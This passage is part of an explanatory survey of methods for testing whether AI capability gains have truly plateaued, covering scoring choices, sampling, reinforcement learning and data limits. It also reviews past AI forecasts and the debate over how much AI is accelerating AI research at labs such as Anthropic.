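The first two rows show the same network, which has only 1,697 parameters. It was first trained on short pieces of each recording, and every piece of an abnormal recording was labeled "abnormal", even if it looked normal. Training on whole recordings corrected this and raised the ceiling by about four points. The first ceiling's stated uncertainty of 0.1 points covers only the fit of the curve, not the effect of changing the training recipe.

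Each curve has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only five dataset sizes, so the ceilings are rough. They also depend on which score is fitted. When Poziomska and colleagues used accuracy instead of AUC, the decision trees had a higher ceiling than one of the networks that had beaten them on AUC. The group attributes the remaining gap above 91% mostly to disagreement among doctors. One could check this by having several experts rate each recording and training on the average rating.

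Changing the input can be just as informative. In *Towards Foundational Models for Single-Chip Radar*, Huang, Prabhakara and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to reconstruct 3D scenes from a cheap radar, with a laser scanner supplying the correct answers. Most radar software discards weak signals before any learning begins. Doing the same here raised the loss by 31.5%, more than removing nine-tenths of the training data did. Ten times as much data lowered the loss by about 20%, whereas enlarging the model from 4 million to 149 million parameters made little difference.

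They also estimated how long the gains from data could continue. They trained a small model on the test data itself to find a loss that no model could fairly be expected to beat, then extended the trend until it reached that loss, at about 100 times their current data. Their summary presents this as the amount of data needed to exploit the model fully, but it is only an upper limit on how far the trend can continue, and the trend could flatten much sooner.

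A test in which modest changes don't move the floor is less informative than one in which they do, because variants of one method tend to share its weaknesses. Some improvements also appear only when several things change together, as with the thousand-layer networks in reinforcement learning.

### Replacing a pass-or-fail score

A performance curve may look flat because of how researchers score the answers. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that large language models had "emergent abilities", which were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly at some size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring method.

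Suppose a model has to write a five-digit sum and gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

| Each digit right | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |

The model improves by the same amount at each step, but a researcher who gives credit only when the whole answer is correct sees almost no improvement and then a sudden jump. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row would probably score zero.

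Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 on multiplication and addition. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking the whole answer, the jumps in performance between model sizes turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the strict marking but generated many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also reviewed claimed jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. Over 92% had appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring, neither of which gives partial credit.

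This test takes little extra compute because it reuses answers the models have already produced. When a field grades answers as pass or fail, as in the 2021 study of competition mathematics, the test can reveal progress that doesn't show up in the headline score.

But some jumps remain after the change of score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, by the probability they assigned to the right choice. Performance still stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level, then rose. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, objects to the formula that Schaeffer's group used to detect jumps, which divides the total gain by the typical gain between neighbouring sizes. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10 = 8.5,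 which is below the group's threshold for a jump.

Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained on addition from different random starting points. The results fell into two clusters even with a continuous score. A lab that trains one model of each size could therefore see a plateau because of an unlucky run.

A continuous score can also make researchers too optimistic. A program that gets four digits of every five-digit sum right is closer to adding correctly than one that gets two right, but neither is useful for accounting, and the better one may never get the last digit right.

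### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

A model may do no better than chance on a task when given a few examples in its prompt, yet do well after some extra training on that task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this to predict when larger models would succeed from a prompt alone.

They took copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different stages of its training, and fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of task data. For any given amount, the copies performed near chance until their original training loss was low enough, and then they began to improve. With more task data, this threshold moved towards weaker models. The researchers described the threshold as

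E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

where D is the number of task examples and k, α and C are fitted constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains. That gave a prediction of how good a model must be to succeed without fine-tuning, which they compared with the results of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The predictions were accurate on all four benchmarks. To test how early they could have made them, Snell and colleagues repeated the exercise without the better-trained copies. They could predict success on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful one, compared with 3.9 times less for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions. On MMLU, predictions from models with less than about 10^22 FLOP failed. OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its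 compute, but those smaller models could already do the tasks to some degree.

Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. The team also used fine-tuned versions to estimate that the same kind of model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a plausible range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this prediction.

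All these forecasts assume that the method stays the same. Two model families that differed only in their training text reached the threshold for MMLU at different points. The test predicted which would reach it first, but a developer who planned to improve the text later could not have relied on the threshold for the original text. Snell and colleagues also don't know why fine-tuning works. It may speed up learning that would have happened anyway, or bring out an ability the model already has. Larger models were already known to succeed on all four benchmarks, so the study could not show how often the test wrongly predicts success.

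### Drawing many answers

A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has an ability that its average score barely shows. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this by having models answer each problem up to 10,000 times and calculating coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer.

| Model and task | One attempt | Many attempts |
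|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, repairing real software | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma with 2 billion parameters, contest programming | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia with 160 million parameters, MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes, contest programming | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

The best system at the time repaired 43% of the software problems in one attempt, and a weaker model could beat that by trying repeatedly. Tests that came with the software identified the successful repairs, but the mathematics problems had no such checker. When one Llama 3 model went from 100 to 10,000 answers per problem, the share of MATH problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share for which the best available selection method chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Minerva's results had shown a similar gap.

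The last row is also useful, because the researchers suspected that Pythia had been trained on too little computer code. More inference compute looked hopeless for that family, and the obvious thing to try was more or different training data.

But even a model that writes random text will solve every problem given enough attempts, so high coverage at 10,000 attempts may mean very little. Lucky guesses are most likely when answers are short. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. To check whether their own results were luck, Brown and colleagues read 105 pieces of reasoning behind correct answers to school mathematics problems and found that over 90% were sound. Those problems are much easier than AIME, and nobody seems to have checked Pythia's 57% in the same way. Automatic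 checkers also make mistakes. In the software benchmark, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a repair on one run and fail the same repair on another.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The same measurement is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models new abilities or makes them choose more reliably among answers they could already produce.

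Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had narrowed what the models could do. They also read some of the reasoning and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard school problems that the original model had solved, and for five of the six AIME problems they could judge.

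Critics first objected to the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an answer only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that by this measure reinforcement learning helped however many attempts the model was given.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, had a different objection. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, its chance of success is probably around 1/8, and its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is

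1 − (7/8)^256 ≈ 1

More practice on that problem cannot improve coverage, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lose it rare successes on other problems. In their experiment, most of the training from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data was wasted in this way. Accuracy with one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while coverage at 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times, but it failed on a larger number that the original had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes so far, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

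Such problems are hard to learn from, because training has nothing to reward when every attempt fails. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave the model worked solutions to about 20 problems near its limit before each of three rounds of training. Coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gain was not due to reinforcement learning alone.

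*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that makes the two sides seem closer. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then has about a 1% chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it solves the problem in about 12% of attempts. The model can now solve a problem that was previously out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

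Experiments suggest that much of the change reinforcement learning makes to a model is small. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied a model whose accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 19.3% with reinforcement learning. They had the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the original model's accuracy to 18.4%. Just forcing the original model to begin with the word "Alright" raised it to 13.2%. In November, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reported that the training changed a model's output without reshaping how it represents arithmetic errors internally. A review from February, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), called the debate unresolved and suggested that the answer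 depends on how close a task is to the limit of the original model.

People looking for latent scalability can use a positive result without settling this dispute, because a model that sometimes finds a sound solution could do so more often with better training or selection. The dispute does matter for negative results. The problems that became solvable in Chen's experiment show that 256 failures on a problem do not prove that a model cannot learn to solve it. These studies also used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they may be a poor guide to the largest training runs.

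### Fixing the data and adding compute

Developers train on more text every year, and good text may run out. Extra compute would then help only if models can still learn from text they have already seen. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by using only 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute.

With standard settings, adding compute soon stopped helping. Repeating the text too often or making the model too large caused it to memorise the text and do worse on new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75, and someone who stopped there would have concluded that only more data could lower it.

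The researchers then retuned the settings for each size of model. The most important was weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value for the largest models was about 30 times the customary one. With it, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a technique called ensembling. The estimated floor for many large models together was 3.17. So the same 200 million tokens had an apparent limit of 3.75, 3.43 or 3.17, depending on the method.

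To reach a loss of 3.17, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text. That estimate comes from extrapolating twice, first to an unlimited number of models and then to models of unlimited size. The best ensemble the team trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times as much text. Users also don't have to run all the models. A single model with 300 million parameters, trained on text written by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

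Even a careful group could have underestimated the gain by reusing the settings that were best for a single model. Members of an ensemble did better with more repetition and less weight decay. For one size of ensemble, the single-model settings would have put the floor at 3.34 instead of 3.27.

The main doubt is whether the savings hold at larger scale. Kim and colleagues found similar savings when they repeated the test with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but developers of large models use thousands of times more. They did get encouraging results when they continued training an existing model on mathematical text. A combination of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on 73 billion. Even a positive result doesn't settle whether the extra compute costs less than finding more text.

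### Tasks on which larger models did worse

In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, invited people to find tasks on which larger language models do worse. The report by Ian McKenzie and colleagues (2023) describes 11 winning tasks. In one, the model must finish a famous saying with an unexpected word. Larger models have memorized the saying better and are more likely to complete it the usual way, despite the instructions.

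Many of the falling curves did not keep falling with more compute, although a falling curve looks like stronger evidence against scale than a flat one. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested models trained with about five times as much compute as those in the contest. Performance still declined on only four of the 11 tasks, while it fell and then rose on six and simply improved on one. One likely reason for the reversals is that medium-sized models become good at an easy but wrong version of the task, such as reciting the saying, while larger ones learn to follow the instructions. Giving the models an example or having them reason in steps helped further.

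McKenzie's group also found the opposite reversal, in which performance improved at first and then got worse as models grew. Extrapolating from a few model sizes can therefore lead to predictions that are too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### Protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids in known proteins, much as other language models predict words. Researchers also use these models to judge mutations, and expect a mutation to be harmful if the model assigns the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original.

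Gains from model size have levelled off in predicting the effects of protein mutations. ProteinGym, a benchmark that Pascal Notin and colleagues published in 2023, compares these predictions with the results of more than 200 laboratory experiments. For Meta's ESM-2 models, the average correlation with the experiments is about 0.41 at 650 million parameters and 0.40 at 15 billion, even though the larger models are better at predicting missing amino acids and inferring a protein's shape. A researcher who used the model's loss, a smooth, continuous score, instead of the benchmark would have expected mutation predictions to improve with size, but they did not.

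Part of the problem is how researchers turn the model's probabilities into a prediction. In 2025 Chao Hou and colleagues at Columbia University found that larger models often assign such a high probability to a natural protein that they rate nearly every mutation as very unlikely, and their scores then no longer separate harmful mutations from harmless ones. Predictions were best when the model gave the natural protein a moderate probability.

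The data may also be misleading. Eli Weinstein and colleagues argued in 2022 that natural proteins reflect shared ancestry as well as function, so a model that fits them more closely can get worse at predicting the effects of mutations. The method clearly matters too. ProSST, which has only about 110 million parameters but also uses the protein's three-dimensional structure, reaches a correlation of about 0.5.

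Size began to help again when researchers changed the task and the training. In 2025 Aadyot Bhatnagar and colleagues at Profluent, a protein design company, trained models of up to 46 billion parameters and ran laboratory tests on the proteins the models generated. Larger models produced working proteins from a wider range of families. Fine-tuning on laboratory measurements also improved larger models more, including at predicting the effects of mutations. This is good evidence that the plateau was not a general limit on the benefits of larger protein models. But these studies used different models and measures, so nobody can yet say how much of the plateau was due to the task, the data or the method.

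### How far to trust each test

No one has measured the error rates of the five tests across fields. Most of the studies above began with a task on which larger models were known to succeed, or reported a change that had worked, so, like the case histories, they were selected by outcome.

| Test | What it needs | What a positive result supports | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the method modestly | Several well-tuned versions, each run at several sizes | Part of the floor is due to the method | Floors fitted to a few points are unreliable, and similar methods can share a limit |
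| Use a continuous score | Existing answers or probabilities | Models are improving although their pass rate looks flat | Partial progress may never lead to correct answers |
| Fine-tune small models | Saved copies of a model and examples of the task | A somewhat larger model of the same kind will succeed | It has worked only about two to four times ahead in compute |
| Draw many answers | Cheap sampling and a reliable checker | The model can already find some correct answers | Lucky guesses and faulty checkers inflate the result |
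| Fix the data and add compute | Spare compute and a thorough search for good settings | Compute can make up for some missing data | The largest gains are extrapolated from small experiments |

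## The record of forecasts, and the dispute over what limits AI research now

Most forecasts of AI capability combine a guess about how fast compute, data and research labour will grow with a guess about how much each will help. Forecasters usually base the second guess on the methods in use at the time. If a new method makes compute more useful, the forecast will be too low, even if the forecaster correctly predicted how much compute people would buy. Forecasters can also wrongly expect a shortage to stop progress because they don't foresee a new method that needs less of the scarce input.

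Forecasts can be far off, as they were for the MATH benchmark. Extending the 2021 trend to the size of Google's largest 2022 model gives a score of only about 10%. Professional forecasters, who could also allow for better methods, expected 12.7% by the middle of 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

### Steinhardt's contest

Those forecasts came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose group had helped create MATH, organised in August 2021. He used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and asked forecasters to predict the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Forecasters assigned probabilities to the possible scores, and the payment rule rewarded them for stating what they believed.

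| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying small pictures altered to fool the program | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The results for MATH and MMLU were far outside the range that forecasters thought likely. The other two results were closer to the forecasts, but still near the edge of that range.

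Chance timing made the forecast's miss on MATH look worse. Google published its score of 50.3% on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, when the record was about 7%, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic.

Hypermind also limited how uncertain a forecaster could claim to be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the limit might have made his MMLU forecast worse but that he would have missed on MATH anyway. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, to predict MATH scores for 2026 with no such limit. The group gave only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3%, even with four more years.

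Machine-learning researchers might not have done better. Steinhardt himself had thought the crowd's forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high. When his group released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

One reason to be less certain in 2021 was that hardly anyone had yet tried to do well on MATH. On LAMBADA, an older test in which a program guesses the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's release. A low score on a new benchmark may only mean that people have tried just two or three methods so far.

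### The second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. For MATH he considered past trends, but he also listed specific possible improvements, such as a larger model, more mathematical text and a better way of choosing among answers. He estimated how many points each would add. These estimates implied a gain of about 14 points. The actual gain was 19 points, to 69.6%, slightly below the middle of his overall forecast. His MMLU forecast was a little low. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well as he did.

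Hypermind's forecasters got MATH roughly right this time but again badly underestimated MMLU. They expected 72.5% on MMLU, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing systems should already give 74.2%.

His list left out an important factor, the growth in training data. He had estimated the benefit of a larger model as if its data would stay the same, although developers usually increase both. The better results in 2023 are only modest evidence that forecasters had learned to anticipate new methods, because the big change had already happened. In another tournament, which began that summer, many of the experienced general forecasters had apparently not even heard of Google's result. The group initially gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would exceed 55% by 2024, although the record was already 50%.

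### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

A larger survey asked 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its social media posts, to predict progress during 2025. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results with the survey's organisers:

| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
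| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good overall, although the one for SWE-bench was too high. The "before" scores help explain the overall accuracy. OpenAI announced o3 around the time people were answering, and it raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Forecasters who knew this had to guess how far reasoning models would improve, whereas the 2021 contestants would have had to foresee that someone would develop a better method.

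Revenue was harder to predict. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that even with the correct figure, the usual guess of two- to threefold growth would have produced a forecast of at most $19.2 billion.

Some predictions for 2025 greatly overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of scored forecasts, includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, and another that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI reasoning model solving a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came about eight months after that deadline. This shows that a forecaster can foresee a development and still get the date wrong, though one failed forecast at 60% is not evidence of poor judgement.

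In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. In each of five areas, Cotra gave one task an 80% chance and a harder one a 20% chance. By mid-August AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved every problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, but it had not organised a wedding. It had probably also met the harder mathematical target, a publishable paper, although people disagreed about whether AI could write up its own proofs well enough. Cotra concluded that mathematics was well ahead of the predictions, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule.

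These forecasts were too low more often than too high, especially for mathematics. But the sample is small, and the forecasts overlap because most concern language models between 2021 and 2026, when progress was unusually fast.

### Forecasts of compute and data

Forecasts of the inputs have also been wrong. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. They thought it would be a mistake to assume the trend would end soon.

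The trend ended almost at once. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program at the top of the chart, appeared in October 2017, and GPT-3 followed 31 months later. At the old rate, the compute used in the largest run would have grown more than 500-fold in that time, but GPT-3 used at most about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that growth has been four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Language models still improved enormously between 2017 and 2020, so a forecast that tied progress to the old growth rate would also have been wrong about progress.

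Data forecasts were wrong for a different reason. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will We Run Out of Data?* that developers would probably use up the supply of high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 revision moved this to between 2026 and 2032. The amount of text in the world had hardly changed, but other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train a model as well as books and scientific papers, which made the usable supply about five times larger. Models could also be trained on the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied the effective supply by another two to five.

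The 2022 forecast was reasonable given the methods known at the time. It predicted supply, so it was not a misdiagnosis, but it treated the amount of "high-quality text" as fixed, even though methods partly determine which text counts as high quality.

Better methods may only postpone the shortage of text. If training sets grow two- to threefold a year, a method that needs a fifth as much text, like the one Kim and colleagues tested on a small scale, would delay it by one and a half to two and a half years. The lack of any obvious slowdown by late 2026 is only weak evidence that text remains plentiful, since many recent gains came from reinforcement learning and inference compute.

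### Biological anchors

Cotra published the best-known forecast based on compute in 2020, while working for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. It estimated when someone would be able to afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Cotra first asked how much compute this would take with the methods of 2020, and used biology as a guide. One estimate counted the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. Another counted everything that animals' nervous systems have computed in the course of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP. Most of the weight went to estimates in between, which assumed a neural network comparable to a brain and calculated its training:

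training compute = F × H × K·P^0.8

F is the compute the network uses per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K·P^0.8 is the number of training examples, and H is how many seconds of experience each example takes. H is 1 if the network can learn from each second separately, but about a million if it must work for 12 days before getting feedback on whether it did well. In the second case, training takes about a million times as much compute.

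The model then assumed that compute would get cheaper, developers would spend more, and better methods would reduce the amount needed. It gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Some of its assumptions can now be compared with later estimates:

| Assumption in 2020 | Later evidence | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Better methods halve the compute needed every 2 to 3 years | About every 8 months | Forecast too late |
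| The price of compute halves every 2.5 years | Roughly right | Small |
| The most expensive training run costs $1 billion by 2025 | Probably hundreds of millions | Forecast slightly too early |
| Training examples grow as P^0.8 | Closer to P, as Hoffmann and colleagues found | Forecast too early |

The error about methods was the most important. Halving the compute needed every 2.5 years reduces it by a factor of 4 over five years, whereas a threefold improvement each year reduces it by a factor of 243. Spending more and buying better chips, at the rates the model assumed, would take six to seven years to make up that difference. The error about data is smaller. The model left out a factor of about four for each thousandfold increase in parameters.

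Nobody can yet check H, which had the widest range of all. In 2022 Cotra moved the median forecast to around 2040, partly because training on short tasks now seemed more promising, and partly because AI that automated research would on its own count as transformative.

The model also assumed that better methods reduce the compute needed by the same factor at any scale. If the improvement depends on scale, no single factor applies. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from the MIT experiments that methods improve efficiency 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. The model's calculation requires a figure for training runs far larger than anyone has attempted.

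### METR's time horizons

Many recent forecasts use the 50% time horizon, which doesn't involve compute directly. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

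Unlike a test score, a time horizon has no maximum. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this difference affects how useful compute seems. It compares an engineer who wants a model to get a fixed kind of task right with one who wants it to complete ever longer tasks. As models approach 100% on the fixed task, extra compute looks less and less useful to the first engineer, but the second keeps benefiting from it.

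From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Progress since 2024 has been faster, though the rate depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 without any new progress. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people much longer, and some more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

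Cotra had predicted a METR time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and gave an 80% chance that it would be below 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record from about five hours to about twelve, and Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR has since changed the tasks, so later figures cannot be used to measure exactly how wrong the forecast was.

An essay on the January revision, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. While reinforcement learning used only a small share of compute, developers could expand it much faster than their total budgets. If it rises from 1% of the budget to 50%, it grows fiftyfold, but after that it can at most double unless the total grows. The arithmetic is sound, but it implies slower progress only if developers find no other use of compute that is still small and worth expanding. METR's November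 finding does not settle whether the prediction is right, because growth can be exponential and still slower than before.

### Progress at Anthropic

By late 2026 the most important forecasts were about AI research itself. If AI systems can do more of that research, progress might speed up until something else limits it, and people disagree about what that would be.

Much of the argument is about Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR examined the company between August and October 2026, and Lorica (2026) summarises the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI and saw no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

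The estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument about bottlenecks.

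Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that even specialists had expected less acceleration. METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's earlier work on ARC-AGI had given an early hint of what inference compute could do.

### Research labour or compute for experiments

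Greenblatt has also proposed a simple model of how labour and compute combine:

rate of progress in methods ∝ L^0.55 × E^0.45

L is research labour, human or AI, and E is compute for experiments. If E stays the same, doubling the rate requires 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, times as much labour. In July a researcher at METR (2026) made the same estimate of the speedup that Anthropic's staff would need.

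Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gave a higher figure. Capability depends on training compute as well as methods, so if only methods speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. With equal exponents for labour and compute, that takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raised Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speedup. The agreement gives the estimate only limited support, because people judge their own productivity badly and Cotra's figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

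These calculations suggest that labour is the main limit. On this view, laboratories had more ideas than people to test them, so AI that writes and runs the tests removes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months. That fits this view, because OpenAI chose to use the compute for AI labour when it could have run more experiments.

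Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI explains less than half of that acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute both double, Greenblatt's equation also gives a doubled rate of progress, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves 44% for AI, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion. METR's finding about training compute does not refute this argument, because a laboratory can expand its experiments without speeding up the growth of its final training runs.

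By one estimate, experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. Experiments may also need more compute as models grow. If an improvement appears only at large scale, a thousand AI researchers with small computers will either miss it or be unable to tell that it works.

The equation assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. But if each idea needs a test of fixed size, extra labour is useless once all the computers are in use. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading laboratories to try to measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other. They found that labour is a poor substitute for compute only if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

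Cunningham and colleagues estimate from past rates of progress that AI's help would sustain the acceleration by itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) made research at least 15% more productive. The ECI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. By spring 2026, Anthropic engineers reported working four times as fast with AI, a gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). A gain of 15% per point would have required them to work more than nine times as fast.

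The group thinks the fourfold figure is too high but expects the gain per point to rise. The 15% threshold also rests on the assumption that better methods and more training compute raise capability in the same way, so it would change if improvements depend on scale.

### Judgement about which experiments to run

Labour and compute both produce little if researchers run the wrong experiments. AI seems to be getting better at judging which experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published by Anthropic, of how well Claude and human researchers made decisions about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 beat the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures don't measure how much the models' choices would have sped up the research.

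Better judgement could partly replace compute. Making each experiment twice as useful would have the same effect in Greenblatt's equation as doubling E, and would speed up progress by about 37%. If models came to choose reliably better than people, human judgement would no longer be the scarce input, at least for decisions like these.

METR found that models were weaker on less well-defined problems. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They could still make good decisions about experiments, because the results of an experiment often show whether it was worth running, whereas nobody can quickly check whether a new evaluation measures something important.

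Cunningham and colleagues explain why such a weakness could matter a great deal. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost one unit, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls only from 2 units to 1.01. Progress would speed up for a while and then depend on the process that still needs human judgement.

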